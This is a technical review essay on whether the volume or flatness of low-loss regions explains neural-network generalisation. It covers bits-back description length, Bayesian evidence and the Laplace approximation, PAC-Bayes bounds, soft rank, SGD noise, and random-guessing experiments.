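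A counting argument shows why a network that has a short code and fits the training data should also do well on new data. At most 2ᴷ networks have codes of K bits. A network with a true error rate of at least 2% labels 50,000 random examples correctly with probability at most 0.98^50,000, or about 10⁻⁴³⁹. With K = 1,000, the chance that any of these networks has such a high error rate and still fits all the data is below 10⁻¹³⁷. A perfect fit with a 1,000-bit code therefore almost guarantees a true error rate under 2%. The argument fails if the sender chooses the coding scheme after seeing the labels, because the scheme could then give any network a one-bit code.

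Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count bits using the box that they fit inside the low-loss region. If weight i can move by Δᵢ either way, it takes −log Δᵢ bits to state, so the total is minus the log of the box's volume, up to a constant. This method implicitly gives every weight the same uniform prior, although they present it as an advantage that the method needs no "good" prior. The prior is implicit because the count leaves out the range of the weights. Stating a weight to within ±0.01 takes 6.6 bits if the weight lies between −1 and 1, and 13.3 bits if between −100 and 100.

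Their justification also requires two assumptions about the full relation between inputs and outputs, of which the training set is a sample. The first is that even fitting the full relation would leave some weights loosely determined. The second, the "closeness assumption", is that every minimum of the training error lies near weights that fit the full relation well. The bad solutions that Wu and colleagues deliberately produced violate the closeness assumption, because they fit the training images but fail on the test set.

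In one experiment with 200 noisy training points, ten networks trained by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's method came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, while ten ordinary networks were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. But the method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so it is hard to separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network.

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed how to count bits without deciding how coarsely to round. Sender and receiver agree on a prior P in advance, and training gives the sender a whole distribution Q over weights. The "bits back" scheme then has four steps:

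1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw exact weights w from Q, on a very fine grid with spacing t.
2. The sender transmits w in a code based on P. For a single weight this takes −log₂ P(w) − log₂ t bits, which is a lot on a fine grid.
3. The sender transmits the corrections, so the receiver now has the weights and all the labels.
4. The receiver runs the same training algorithm on the same data and obtains Q. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 1. There were −log₂ Q(w) − log₂ t of them.

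Those random bits could have carried some other message, so they count as a refund. The grid spacing cancels, and the average net cost is the KL divergence

KL(Q‖P) = average over Q of log₂(Q(w)/P(w))

If Q is the prior P restricted to a low-loss region A, then Q(w) equals P(w)/P(A) everywhere in A, and the description length is exactly −log₂ P(A) bits. Each halving of the region's prior probability adds one bit. By this formula, the estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes. When Scherlis and Belrose discuss description length, they instead use a uniform Q over the region. The description length then falls as the region's ordinary volume grows and rises with its average squared distance from the centre of the prior.

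Hinton and van Camp expected a network to generalise well when its weights contain much less information than the training labels. Deep networks can apparently meet a related condition, since *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which they compress their training data even when the compressed size includes the information needed to encode their parameters.

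The answer still depends on the prior P. Hinton and van Camp used the data to choose the mean and variance of their prior, which they admitted was "a funny kind of prior", and did not count the bits needed to transmit those two numbers. Two numbers take few bits, but doing the same with a prior that has thousands of adjustable numbers would leave out much of the true description length.

### Bayesian evidence

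The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over the prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as cross-entropy is, a network with parameters θ gives the labels probability exp(−NL(θ)). Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision τ, which means variance 1/τ in every direction (τ is no longer a temperature). Then

Evidence = (τ/2π)^(n/2) ∫ exp(−NL(θ) − ½τ|θ|²) dθ

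The Laplace approximation replaces the exponent with its second-order Taylor expansion around its highest point, θ̂. At distance t along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian, the exponent has dropped by ½(Nλᵢ + τ)t². That direction's share of the integral is

√(τ/2π) ∫ exp(−½(Nλᵢ + τ)t²) dt = √(τ/(Nλᵢ + τ))

and multiplying all the directions together gives

Evidence ≈ exp(−NL(θ̂) − ½τ|θ̂|²) × Πᵢ √(τ/(Nλᵢ + τ))

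In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) credit MacKay with first applying Bayesian model comparison to neural networks, in 1992. They describe the product on the right, the Occam factor, as the fraction of the prior's parameter space that is consistent with the data. This is the Gaussian volume formula with a damping constant of c = τ/N. The volume formula left the error tolerance open, but here the number of examples, N, sets it. As N grows, the tolerance and the damping both shrink.

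Suppose 100 directions have Nλ = 10⁴ and τ = 1. Each multiplies the evidence by 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, which lowers the log evidence by ½ log₂ 10,001 ≈ 6.64 bits. Together they lower it by about 664 bits. Flat directions contribute a factor of 1, so even a million of them would leave the evidence unchanged. Doubling the number of examples lowers the log evidence by about another half a bit for each steep direction.

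The other factor penalises distance from the prior's centre. If θ̂ lies one unit away along each of the 100 steep directions, the penalty is 50 nats (natural-log units), or 72 bits, which brings the total to 736 bits. Smith and Le compare the evidence with that of a null model that gives every class equal probability. For 1,000 images in ten classes, the null model needs 3,322 bits, so a network that fits them all confidently with a total of 736 bits is far more plausible. For 200 images, the null model needs only 664 bits, so it is more plausible than the network, even though the network fits every image.

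The distance penalty also partly guards against classifiers that look flat only because they are confident. In the earlier example, doubling the last layer's weights divided 100 eigenvalues by at least 37. Dividing them by exactly 37 improves the Occam factor by about 260 bits. But if that layer has 1,000 weights of size 1, doubling them adds 1,500 nats, or 2,164 bits, to the distance penalty. Granziol's finding that weight decay gives sharper but better classifiers also held for larger models, up to wide residual networks on CIFAR-100. The Bayesian evidence can be consistent with this result, while the pseudo-determinant alone would rank the networks in the wrong order.

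Inferring generalisation from the evidence depends on the prior being right. Real labels don't come from a network drawn from the prior, but if they did, the probability that this network lies in a given region would be proportional to the region's share of the evidence. Of two regions with equal loss, the larger would then be more likely to contain it.

The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) points out an inconsistency in the usual choice of a Gaussian prior. If we average the posterior (the prior updated on the data) over all the datasets we might see, we should get the prior back. But a Gaussian prior is densest at θ = 0, where a network fits almost nothing, so realistic posteriors put very little probability there.

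Evidence also isn't the same thing as test error. By the chain rule of probability,

log P(y₁, …, y_N) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(y_N | y₁, …, y_(N−1))

so the evidence scores every prediction along the way, including those made after only a few examples. Test error depends only on predictions made after all N. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.9. Another guesses on the first 200 and then gives the correct answers a probability of 0.99. The first needs 152 bits and the second 212, so the evidence favours the first, although anyone who wants good predictions from now on should choose the second.

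Smith and Le tested the evidence on logistic regression, using 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels, the evidence never favoured the model over guessing. With the true labels it did, and it was highest at the regularisation strength that gave the lowest cross-entropy on test images.

This result is encouraging but limited. Stronger regularisation did not significantly improve test accuracy, so the evidence mainly tracked overconfidence. Regularised logistic regression also has only one minimum, so the experiment compared different priors rather than wide and narrow minima of the same network.

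### Fitting the labels exactly

When a network has more parameters than examples, the perfect fits form a whole surface M, and the earlier volume formula integrates pdet(H)^(−½) over it. Weighting that integral by a prior density π(θ) gives it a direct meaning. For squared loss with independent output gradients, pdet H = det(JJᵀ)/Nᴺ, and so

∫_M π(θ) pdet H(θ)^(−½) dθ = N^(N/2) ∫_M π(θ)/√det(JJᵀ) dθ = N^(N/2) q(y)

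Here q(y) is the probability density with which a network drawn from the prior produces exactly the training labels y. The factor N^(N/2) is the same for every network trained on N examples.

The last step uses the coarea formula, which *A Probabilistic Basis for Low-Rank Matrix Learning* (2025) describes as a joint generalisation of the change-of-variables formula and Fubini's theorem. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives the resulting density in the form used here. The factor √det(JJᵀ) measures how much the network stretches a small perpendicular slice of parameter space when it maps parameters to outputs. Where the stretch is large, only a thin region of parameter space produces outputs close to the labels.

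For the two-parameter network with output ab and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, the integral gives a density of 0.134 at a target of 1 and 0.036 at a target of 2. A network drawn from this prior therefore has about a 0.27% chance of an output within 0.01 of 1, and a 0.07% chance of one within 0.01 of 2. The region around the curve ab = 1 has infinite area but finite probability under the prior. At a target of 0 the density is infinite, because both derivatives of the output are zero where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

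So the integral over all of M measures how readily an architecture produces these particular labels, but it doesn't single out a good solution. To do that, we have to divide M by what the networks predict on a new input. If 90% of the integral comes from networks that answer "cat", then a random network that fits the training labels answers "cat" with probability 0.9. On this reading, volume explains generalisation if most random networks that fit the training data also get new data right. We can't prove this with algebra, and training may not pick solutions in the same proportions.

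*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to compare networks that fit their data perfectly. It shows that the evidence for such a network equals the evidence for a smaller model whose parameters are the training outputs and whose prior is q. The criterion includes (1/N) log det(JJᵀ) at the chosen solution, plus terms for how probable that solution is under the prior and how the prior spreads along M. It requires independent gradients, and it doesn't apply to cross-entropy, because a perfect fit then imposes inequalities instead of equations.

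### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound holds even if the prior is wrong, provided that nobody chose it by looking at the training data. For an error measured between 0 and 1, a common version states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every distribution Q over networks satisfies

new error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, and the KL divergence is in nats.

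Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, derive a similar bound from an inequality that holds for any function φ of the parameters:

average of φ over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^φ over P)

Here φ is N times the generalisation gap. Q can depend on the data, but P can't, so the last average is over networks chosen independently of the training set. Markov's inequality then limits how large this average can be on a typical training set. This step would fail if P depended on the data.

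Volume affects the bound through the KL term, which is ln(1/P(A)) when Q is the prior restricted to region A. If P(A) is 2⁻⁶⁶⁴, or 664 bits, the KL divergence is 460 nats. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound then adds 6.9 percentage points to the training error.

The bound becomes useless when the KL divergence reaches about 2N, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound can be below 1 only if the region's prior probability is at least about 10^(−43,000). At the probability estimated for Pythia 31M, bringing the bound below 1 would require more than 400 million examples.

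Curvature enters if Q is the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, with covariance (NH + τI)⁻¹:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + Nλᵢ/τ) − ½ Σᵢ Nλᵢ/(Nλᵢ + τ) + ½τ|θ̂|²

Flat directions add nothing to either sum, since Q is as wide as the prior along them. The first sum is the penalty from the Occam factor. The second sum cancels when we include the training loss, because the spread of Q raises N times the average loss by the same amount. N times the average training loss plus the KL divergence therefore equals minus the log of the Laplace evidence. In bounds that simply add these two terms, such as the one Hodgkinson and colleagues derive, higher evidence means a lower bound.

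Such bounds can be informative for small networks. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes a bound computed from the Hessian's eigenvalues that stays below its trivial value for fully connected and small convolutional networks on MNIST. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) optimises the width of Q separately along each Hessian eigenvector to try to tighten the bounds.

Larger models need other methods. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on model weights are often vacuous, and instead bounds the error from choosing a prompt. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) notes that informative bounds now exist for language models with billions of parameters, but that strong guarantees need a prior that already favours good predictors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes to language models used as judges,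 using a form of the bound that earlier compression-based work on language models had not explored.

Even so, *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no bound yet describes the performance of current networks satisfactorily. A bound is also only an upper limit, so the weak guarantee given by a small region is not evidence that the network generalises badly.

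### Information criteria and the soft rank

Information criteria estimate the generalisation gap instead of bounding it. The simplest, Akaike's, estimates the gap as n/N, where n is the number of parameters and N is the number of training examples (*On the interplay between noise and curvature*, 2019). For a network with 16 million parameters and 50,000 examples, this gives 320, which is far too large. Takeuchi's criterion, from 1976, also uses the curvature of the loss and the noise in its gradient.

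If individual examples' gradients have variance C along a single direction with curvature λ, the average gradient over N examples has variance C/N. This noise shifts the training minimum away from the minimum for unlimited data by an amount with variance C/(Nλ²). On average, the shift raises the loss on new data by C/(2Nλ) and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the expected gap between the two losses is C/(Nλ). For n directions, the expected gap is tr(H⁻¹C)/N, where C is now the gradients' covariance matrix.

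If the model's predicted probabilities are correct, C equals H, and every direction with non-zero curvature adds 1/N to the gap, however large or small that curvature is. The training minimum varies more along a flatter direction, but the loss also rises more slowly there, and the two effects cancel. So without regularisation, the gap depends on how many directions have curvature, and making them flatter doesn't reduce it.

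Weight decay changes this by adding a constant c to every curvature without adding any noise. Each direction then contributes λ/(λ + c), and N times the gap is

soft rank = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c)

An eigenvalue much larger than c counts as 1, and an eigenvalue much smaller than c counts as 0. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) calls the same quantity effective dimensionality and interprets it as the number of parameters that the data have determined.

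The soft rank is closely related to the damped determinant. Differentiating the log determinant with respect to log c gives

d log det(H + cI) / d log c = Σᵢ c/(λᵢ + c) = n − soft rank

For diag(2, 2, 0) and c = 0.01, the slope is 1.01 and the soft rank is 1.99. The log determinant measures the size of the low-loss region, while the soft rank measures how fast that size changes with the damping.

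These can give very different comparisons. Suppose one minimum has 100 eigenvalues of 1, another has 100 eigenvalues of 100, and c is 10⁻⁴. The first region's cross-section is 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, a difference of 332 bits of evidence, but both soft ranks are almost exactly 100, so the predicted generalisation gaps are almost the same.

The chain rule explains the disagreement. With c = τ/N, the Occam factor's penalty, ½ Σ ln(1 + Nλᵢ/τ), grows with N at a rate of soft rank/(2N), which is also the expected excess loss on new data after N examples. The evidence adds up this excess from the first example onwards. A steeper direction starts to add excess loss after fewer examples, and the evidence still includes that loss long after the direction has stopped affecting predictions. This is a serious problem for predicting the current gap from volume.

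Shoham and colleagues prove that N times the expected gap approaches the soft rank as N grows, apart from an error that vanishes as the weight decay goes to zero. They assume a standard type of negative log-likelihood loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy. The network must also be calibrated. For example, of the images it gives an 80% probability of showing a cat, 80% must show a cat. Finally, its errors and its confidence must be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Together, these conditions make C equal to H.

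The result gives a principled cut-off for small eigenvalues. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* computes Takeuchi's criterion by dropping eigenvalues below a fixed fraction of the largest one. Shoham and colleagues use the actual weight-decay strength as c, so they don't have to pick a fraction.

For uncalibrated networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by tr C/tr H, which is roughly the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. Suppose a two-class network is 99.99% confident about every input, and is right on all the training data but wrong on 1% of new inputs. The ratio is 0.0001 on the training data and about 100 on new data. The gap is therefore about 100 times larger than the soft rank alone implies, and this can't be detected from the training data. They conclude that only the soft-rank factor can be estimated reliably from training data.

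They tested the measures on small fully connected and convolutional networks, using three image datasets reduced to 7-by-7 greyscale pictures. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each measure, computed on training data, and the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. All the measures use the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Gauss-Newton matrix, in place of the Hessian.

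| Measure | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log determinant, damped by the weight decay | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The log determinant did almost as well as the soft rank, and both did far better than the two most popular measures of flatness. However, weight decay varied by seven orders of magnitude across the networks tested. It appears directly in the formulas for the soft rank and the damped determinant, but affects the other two measures only through the trained network. Part of the advantage may come from the information these formulas contain about how strongly each network was regularised.

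The theory also assumes a single minimum and a large number of examples, and neither assumption holds for most modern networks. Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures to find out when Takeuchi's criterion works. The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap near the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which a network is so wide that its output gradients barely change during training and it behaves like a linear model. The correlation disappeared outside that regime, where networks learn new features.

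### Simple functions with expensive weights

All of these measures treat a function as simpler when its weights need less precision, but a function can be simple in other ways. Suppose 1,000 weights must all equal the same number, to one part in 100 of the prior's range. With an independent prior on each weight, specifying them takes 6,644 bits. Stating the number once takes 6.6 bits, plus a short instruction to use it for every weight. A network that shares one weight across all 1,000 positions, as convolutional networks do, needs only the shorter description for the same function.

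Hinton and van Camp discuss a similar case, in which a few weights are near 1 and the rest are near 0. Encoding these weights with a single Gaussian prior takes many bits, so Hinton and van Camp use a prior that mixes several Gaussians and can have a narrow peak at each value.

A sender can even compress the labels without transmitting any weights. The sender transmits the first few labels, and the sender and receiver train identical networks on them. The sender then encodes the next label using the network's predictions, both retrain, and the process repeats. The total message length depends on how quickly the network learns to predict well. A network can give a short message even if its final weights lie in a tiny region, because the receiver reproduces the weights by training.

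## Whether training favours minima with more volume

The Bayesian arguments describe a learner that draws its parameters from the posterior, but real networks are trained by gradient descent. For volume to explain why they generalise, gradient descent must end up in large regions more often than in small ones. The volume hypothesis is the claim that it does.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two forms of the claim that training favours minima with more volume. In the strong form, training samples the posterior, so the probability density of ending at θ is proportional to π(θ)exp(−NL(θ)), where π is the prior density. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the weaker form, among separate regions with equally low loss, the chance of ending in one is proportional to its prior probability, but the distribution inside it can be anything. This weaker form would be enough if all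 the networks in a region made much the same predictions.

For two low-loss regions A and B, the odds split into two factors:

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = [P(A)/P(B)] × [density in A / density in B]

The first factor compares prior probabilities. In the second, "density" means how much training has raised or lowered the average probability of a point in the region since initialisation. Suppose A has prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and B has 10⁻¹²⁰. Even if training favoured the points in B by a factor of 10¹⁵, it would still end in A 100,000 times as often as in B. Scherlis and Belrose therefore also offer a more modest version, in which the volume factor only has to outweigh the density factor.

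### Low-loss regions and basins of attraction

Without noise, gradient descent goes to whichever minimum its starting point leads to. The chance of reaching a minimum is then the prior probability of its basin of attraction, which can be large even if the low-loss region is small. In this sketch, a single parameter runs from 0 to 10:

```
`-._                                _.-'\        /
    `-._                        _.-'     |      |
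        `-._                _.-'         |      |
            `-._        _.-'             |      |
                `-.__.-'                 |______|
                    A                        B
```

Minimum A lies at the bottom of two long slopes, with L = |θ − 4| for θ between 0 and 8. Minimum B is a level floor from 8.5 to 9.5 with steep walls. At a threshold of ε = 0.01, the low-loss region is 0.02 wide at A and 1.0 wide at B, so B contains 98% of the low-loss region. But gradient descent from a uniformly random start ends at A 80% of the time.

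If large low-loss regions usually have large basins of attraction, volume still predicts where training ends, but that is an empirical matter.

### Gradient flow on a quadratic loss

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a quadratic loss, let uᵢ be the distance from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector. The slope in that direction is λᵢuᵢ, so

duᵢ/dt = −λᵢuᵢ, and uᵢ(t) = uᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt)

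If gradient flow begins from points with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in every direction, the spread along the direction with eigenvalue λᵢ is exp(−λᵢt) at time t. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0, the spreads at t = 20 are 2 × 10⁻⁹, 0.14 and 1. The first two differ by a factor of 66 million, but they would differ by a factor of only 3.2 in a posterior much narrower than the prior, where the spread along a curved direction is proportional to 1/√λᵢ. The two distributions agree only along the flat direction, where both keep the spread of the prior.

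So the strong form fails even here. The weaker form holds trivially, because there is only one region and every starting point leads to it, but for the same reason the eigenvalues have no effect on the total.

In a network with output ab and target 1, the minima form a valley along the curve ab = 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve training stops. If a and b start as independent standard Gaussians, one weight ends up more than twice as large as the other in 29% of runs. If we instead draw weights from the same Gaussians and keep only those with ab very close to 1, the figure is 44%. Training therefore reaches these unbalanced minima less often than random sampling does, although all the minima compute the same function.

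### What noise favours

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with random noise of equal strength added in every direction. Given enough time, it reaches a density proportional to exp(−L/T), where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. If we include the prior as a penalty in the loss and set T = 1/N, this density is the posterior.

The difficulty is that crossing a barrier of height ΔL takes a time proportional to exp(ΔL/T). With 50,000 examples, a barrier of 0.01 in the average loss makes this factor e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. Scherlis and Belrose therefore accept the strong form for Langevin dynamics in principle, but only with "unrealistically long mixing times".

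Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The noise in this estimate varies with direction. For squared loss, one example's gradient is its error times ∇fᵢ. If the errors have typical size e and are unrelated to the output gradients, the covariance of this noise is about e²H. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

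Suppose noise makes the parameters fluctuate across a valley in the loss, with variance vᵢ in direction i. These fluctuations raise the average loss by ½Σλᵢvᵢ, where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. This pushes the parameters along the valley towards places where the curvatures are smaller.

With equal noise in every direction, vᵢ = T/λᵢ. As the position s along the valley changes, the strength of the push is

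½ Σᵢ (T/λᵢ) dλᵢ/ds = (T/2) d(log pdet H)/ds

so this noise favours a small pseudo-determinant, as the posterior does. If the noise is proportional to H, the extra noise in steep directions cancels the stronger restoring force there, and vᵢ has the same value v in every direction. The push is then (v/2) d(tr H)/ds, which favours a small trace. Wei and Schwab derived both results in their 2019 study of noise and the Hessian.

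Large steps can favour flatter minima even without noise. A gradient step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, so uᵢ grows in magnitude if λᵢ exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the largest eigenvalue is above 2/η. University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that also traces this preference to training instabilities.

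These mechanisms can push training in opposite directions, for example in a valley whose curvatures change from (100, 0.01) at one end to (2, 2) at the other, the values used in the earlier comparison of flatness measures.

| Mechanism | What it favours | Preferred end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in every direction | Small pseudo-determinant | (100, 0.01), by 2 to 1 per unit length |
| Noise proportional to the Hessian | Small trace | (2, 2) |
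| Large steps | Largest eigenvalue below 2/η | (2, 2), if η is between 0.02 and 1 |

Only the first mechanism matches the volume hypothesis. SGD noise is closer to the second. This noise fades as the errors approach zero, so the drift along the valley stops at a perfect fit unless something such as random label noise keeps it going.

The rate of escape from one minimum to another depends on how the noise varies with curvature. With equal noise in every direction and equal barriers, doubling the curvature λ of a one-dimensional minimum raises the escape rate by a factor of only √2. If the noise strength T is instead proportional to the curvature, so that T = kλ for some constant k, the rate contains the factor exp(−ΔL/(kλ)), where ΔL is the barrier height. For ΔL = 1 and k = 0.1, doubling λ from 1 to 2 multiplies this factor by about 148. In higher dimensions, the noise along the escape route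 matters most, so the rate depends mainly on the curvature in that direction rather than on the determinant or trace of the Hessian.

SGD's exponential preference for the flatter minimum depends on the assumption of equal barriers. If the two minima are instead parabolas with the same distance w to the edge, each barrier is ½λw², so λ cancels out of the exponent and the exponential preference disappears.

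It is hard to tell these theories apart using correlations in trained networks. In deep linear networks with too little data to determine the solution, *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) found that test error correlated with entropy (the logarithm of volume), the Hessian's trace and the total size of the weights.

### Random guessing

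A more direct test is to train without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew a network's weights at random until a draw classified every training example correctly. This "Guess and Check" procedure samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume.

When simple functions have large volumes, there is good reason to expect that guessing random networks until one fits the training examples will find one that generalises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a version of the earlier counting argument that counts the networks tried before one succeeds, instead of the networks with short codes. If one random network in a million computes the correct function, about a million guesses are enough. It is very unlikely that any of these networks has a 10% error rate and still fits 300 random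 examples by luck, but with 32 examples up to 34,000 of them could.

Chiang and colleagues had to use so few training examples that this argument gives no guarantee, because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly with the number of examples. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet the random networks had test accuracy similar to those trained by SGD.

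That similarity depended on comparing networks with the same training loss, after normalising the size of the weights. According to the slides, SGD would otherwise do much better, because most random fits have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between SGD and random guessing to the choice of initial weights. The original initialisation used weights between −1 and 1, which produce large outputs, so once SGD has fitted the labels, the loss and its gradients are tiny and training nearly stops. They generated 2,000 networks by each method to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random guessing. A standard initialisation raised SGD's average to 96.3% but made no difference to random guessing, because rescaling a ReLU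 network's layers doesn't change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing, which already fitted all the training images. Further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD consistently reached networks that make up only a small part of the volume of perfect fits, which is strong evidence against volume as the whole explanation, at least for tiny training sets.

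Widening the network improved generalisation with SGD but left it about the same with random guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made generalisation worse with random guessing and usually with SGD too, which suggests that this effect came from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network, random guessing generalises worse as width increases but better as depth increases, so the effect of depth evidently depends on the task.

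### SGD and Bayesian sampling over functions

Random guessing is impractical with thousands of examples, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, approximated it with a Gaussian process, which gives the distribution of outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 images, and repeated this a million times. They also drew a million samples from the Gaussian process conditioned on the same labels.

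Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under each method. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They found similar agreement for other optimisers, for clothing images and for film reviews, and concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards good solutions.

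The agreement is impressive, but it is a weaker result than agreement on the separate probabilities of 10³⁰ functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. If SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on each of the 100 images, they will therefore assign similar probabilities to most of the functions. The experiment shows that the two methods tend to misclassify the same images.

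The Gaussian process also adds up the total volume of the parameter settings that give a function, wherever they lie, so a match with SGD doesn't show that SGD prefers large individual regions or that the Hessian at a solution measures the relevant volume. The infinite-width approximation applies best to very wide networks, where features change little during training.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the choice of optimiser could weaken the bias towards volume. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly undo the uneven way that parameters map to functions, so they may reduce the advantage that simple functions have. Mingard and colleagues' results don't show a clear penalty for using adaptive optimisers. Networks trained with Adagrad, another adaptive optimiser, had an average error of 1.53%, although their training continued for 64 more passes through the data after they had fitted every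 example.

### Larger training sets

Physicists have other ways to measure volumes too small to find by random guessing. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that a small network's typical perfect fits, weighted by volume, had much higher test accuracy than fits found by conventional training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to more tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. In the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), high-entropy networks generally did better than those trained with SGD, especially when they were narrow.

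These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of data explains the difference, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues tested this by training networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks was the number of networks in it.

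They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It favours moves to combinations of training and test accuracy that it currently estimates to be rare. Each time it visits a combination, it raises its estimate of how many networks have that combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true numbers. Some runs took more than three weeks.

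For the smallest network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the average accuracy of gradient descent. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
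| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but it has to when both methods approach 100% accuracy. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of the two methods' error rates rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The proposed reconciliation is plausible, especially given how closely the error rates in Mingard and colleagues' work agreed at 10,000 images, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it is correct. Networks with binary weights also have no Hessian with respect to those weights, so the result can't show whether the pseudo-determinant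 matters.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* estimated the volumes of individual regions in ordinary networks. For each small training set, Fan, Sandlund and Ko compared the solution found by training on that set with solutions that were found by training on larger sets and also fitted the small one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solution from the small set consistently had the larger estimated volume. But in a spiral classification task and in modular arithmetic, its volume was sometimes smaller than those of the alternatives. The paper concludes that gradient descent is "modestly biased" towards volume.

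The exceptions don't necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because a thousand small regions that each have 1% of a large region's volume have ten times its volume in total. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test, since nobody can count all the small regions. It also means measuring the volume around one trained network isn't enough to tell how likely training was to produce that kind of network.

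Pakman and colleagues have a more basic objection to explaining generalisation by volume. Which networks generalise well depends on the correct answers to new inputs, which the training set alone doesn't determine. If those answers were different, each region would have the same volume, but other networks would generalise well. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume of good solutions as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, and this bias helps only when the correct function is simple.

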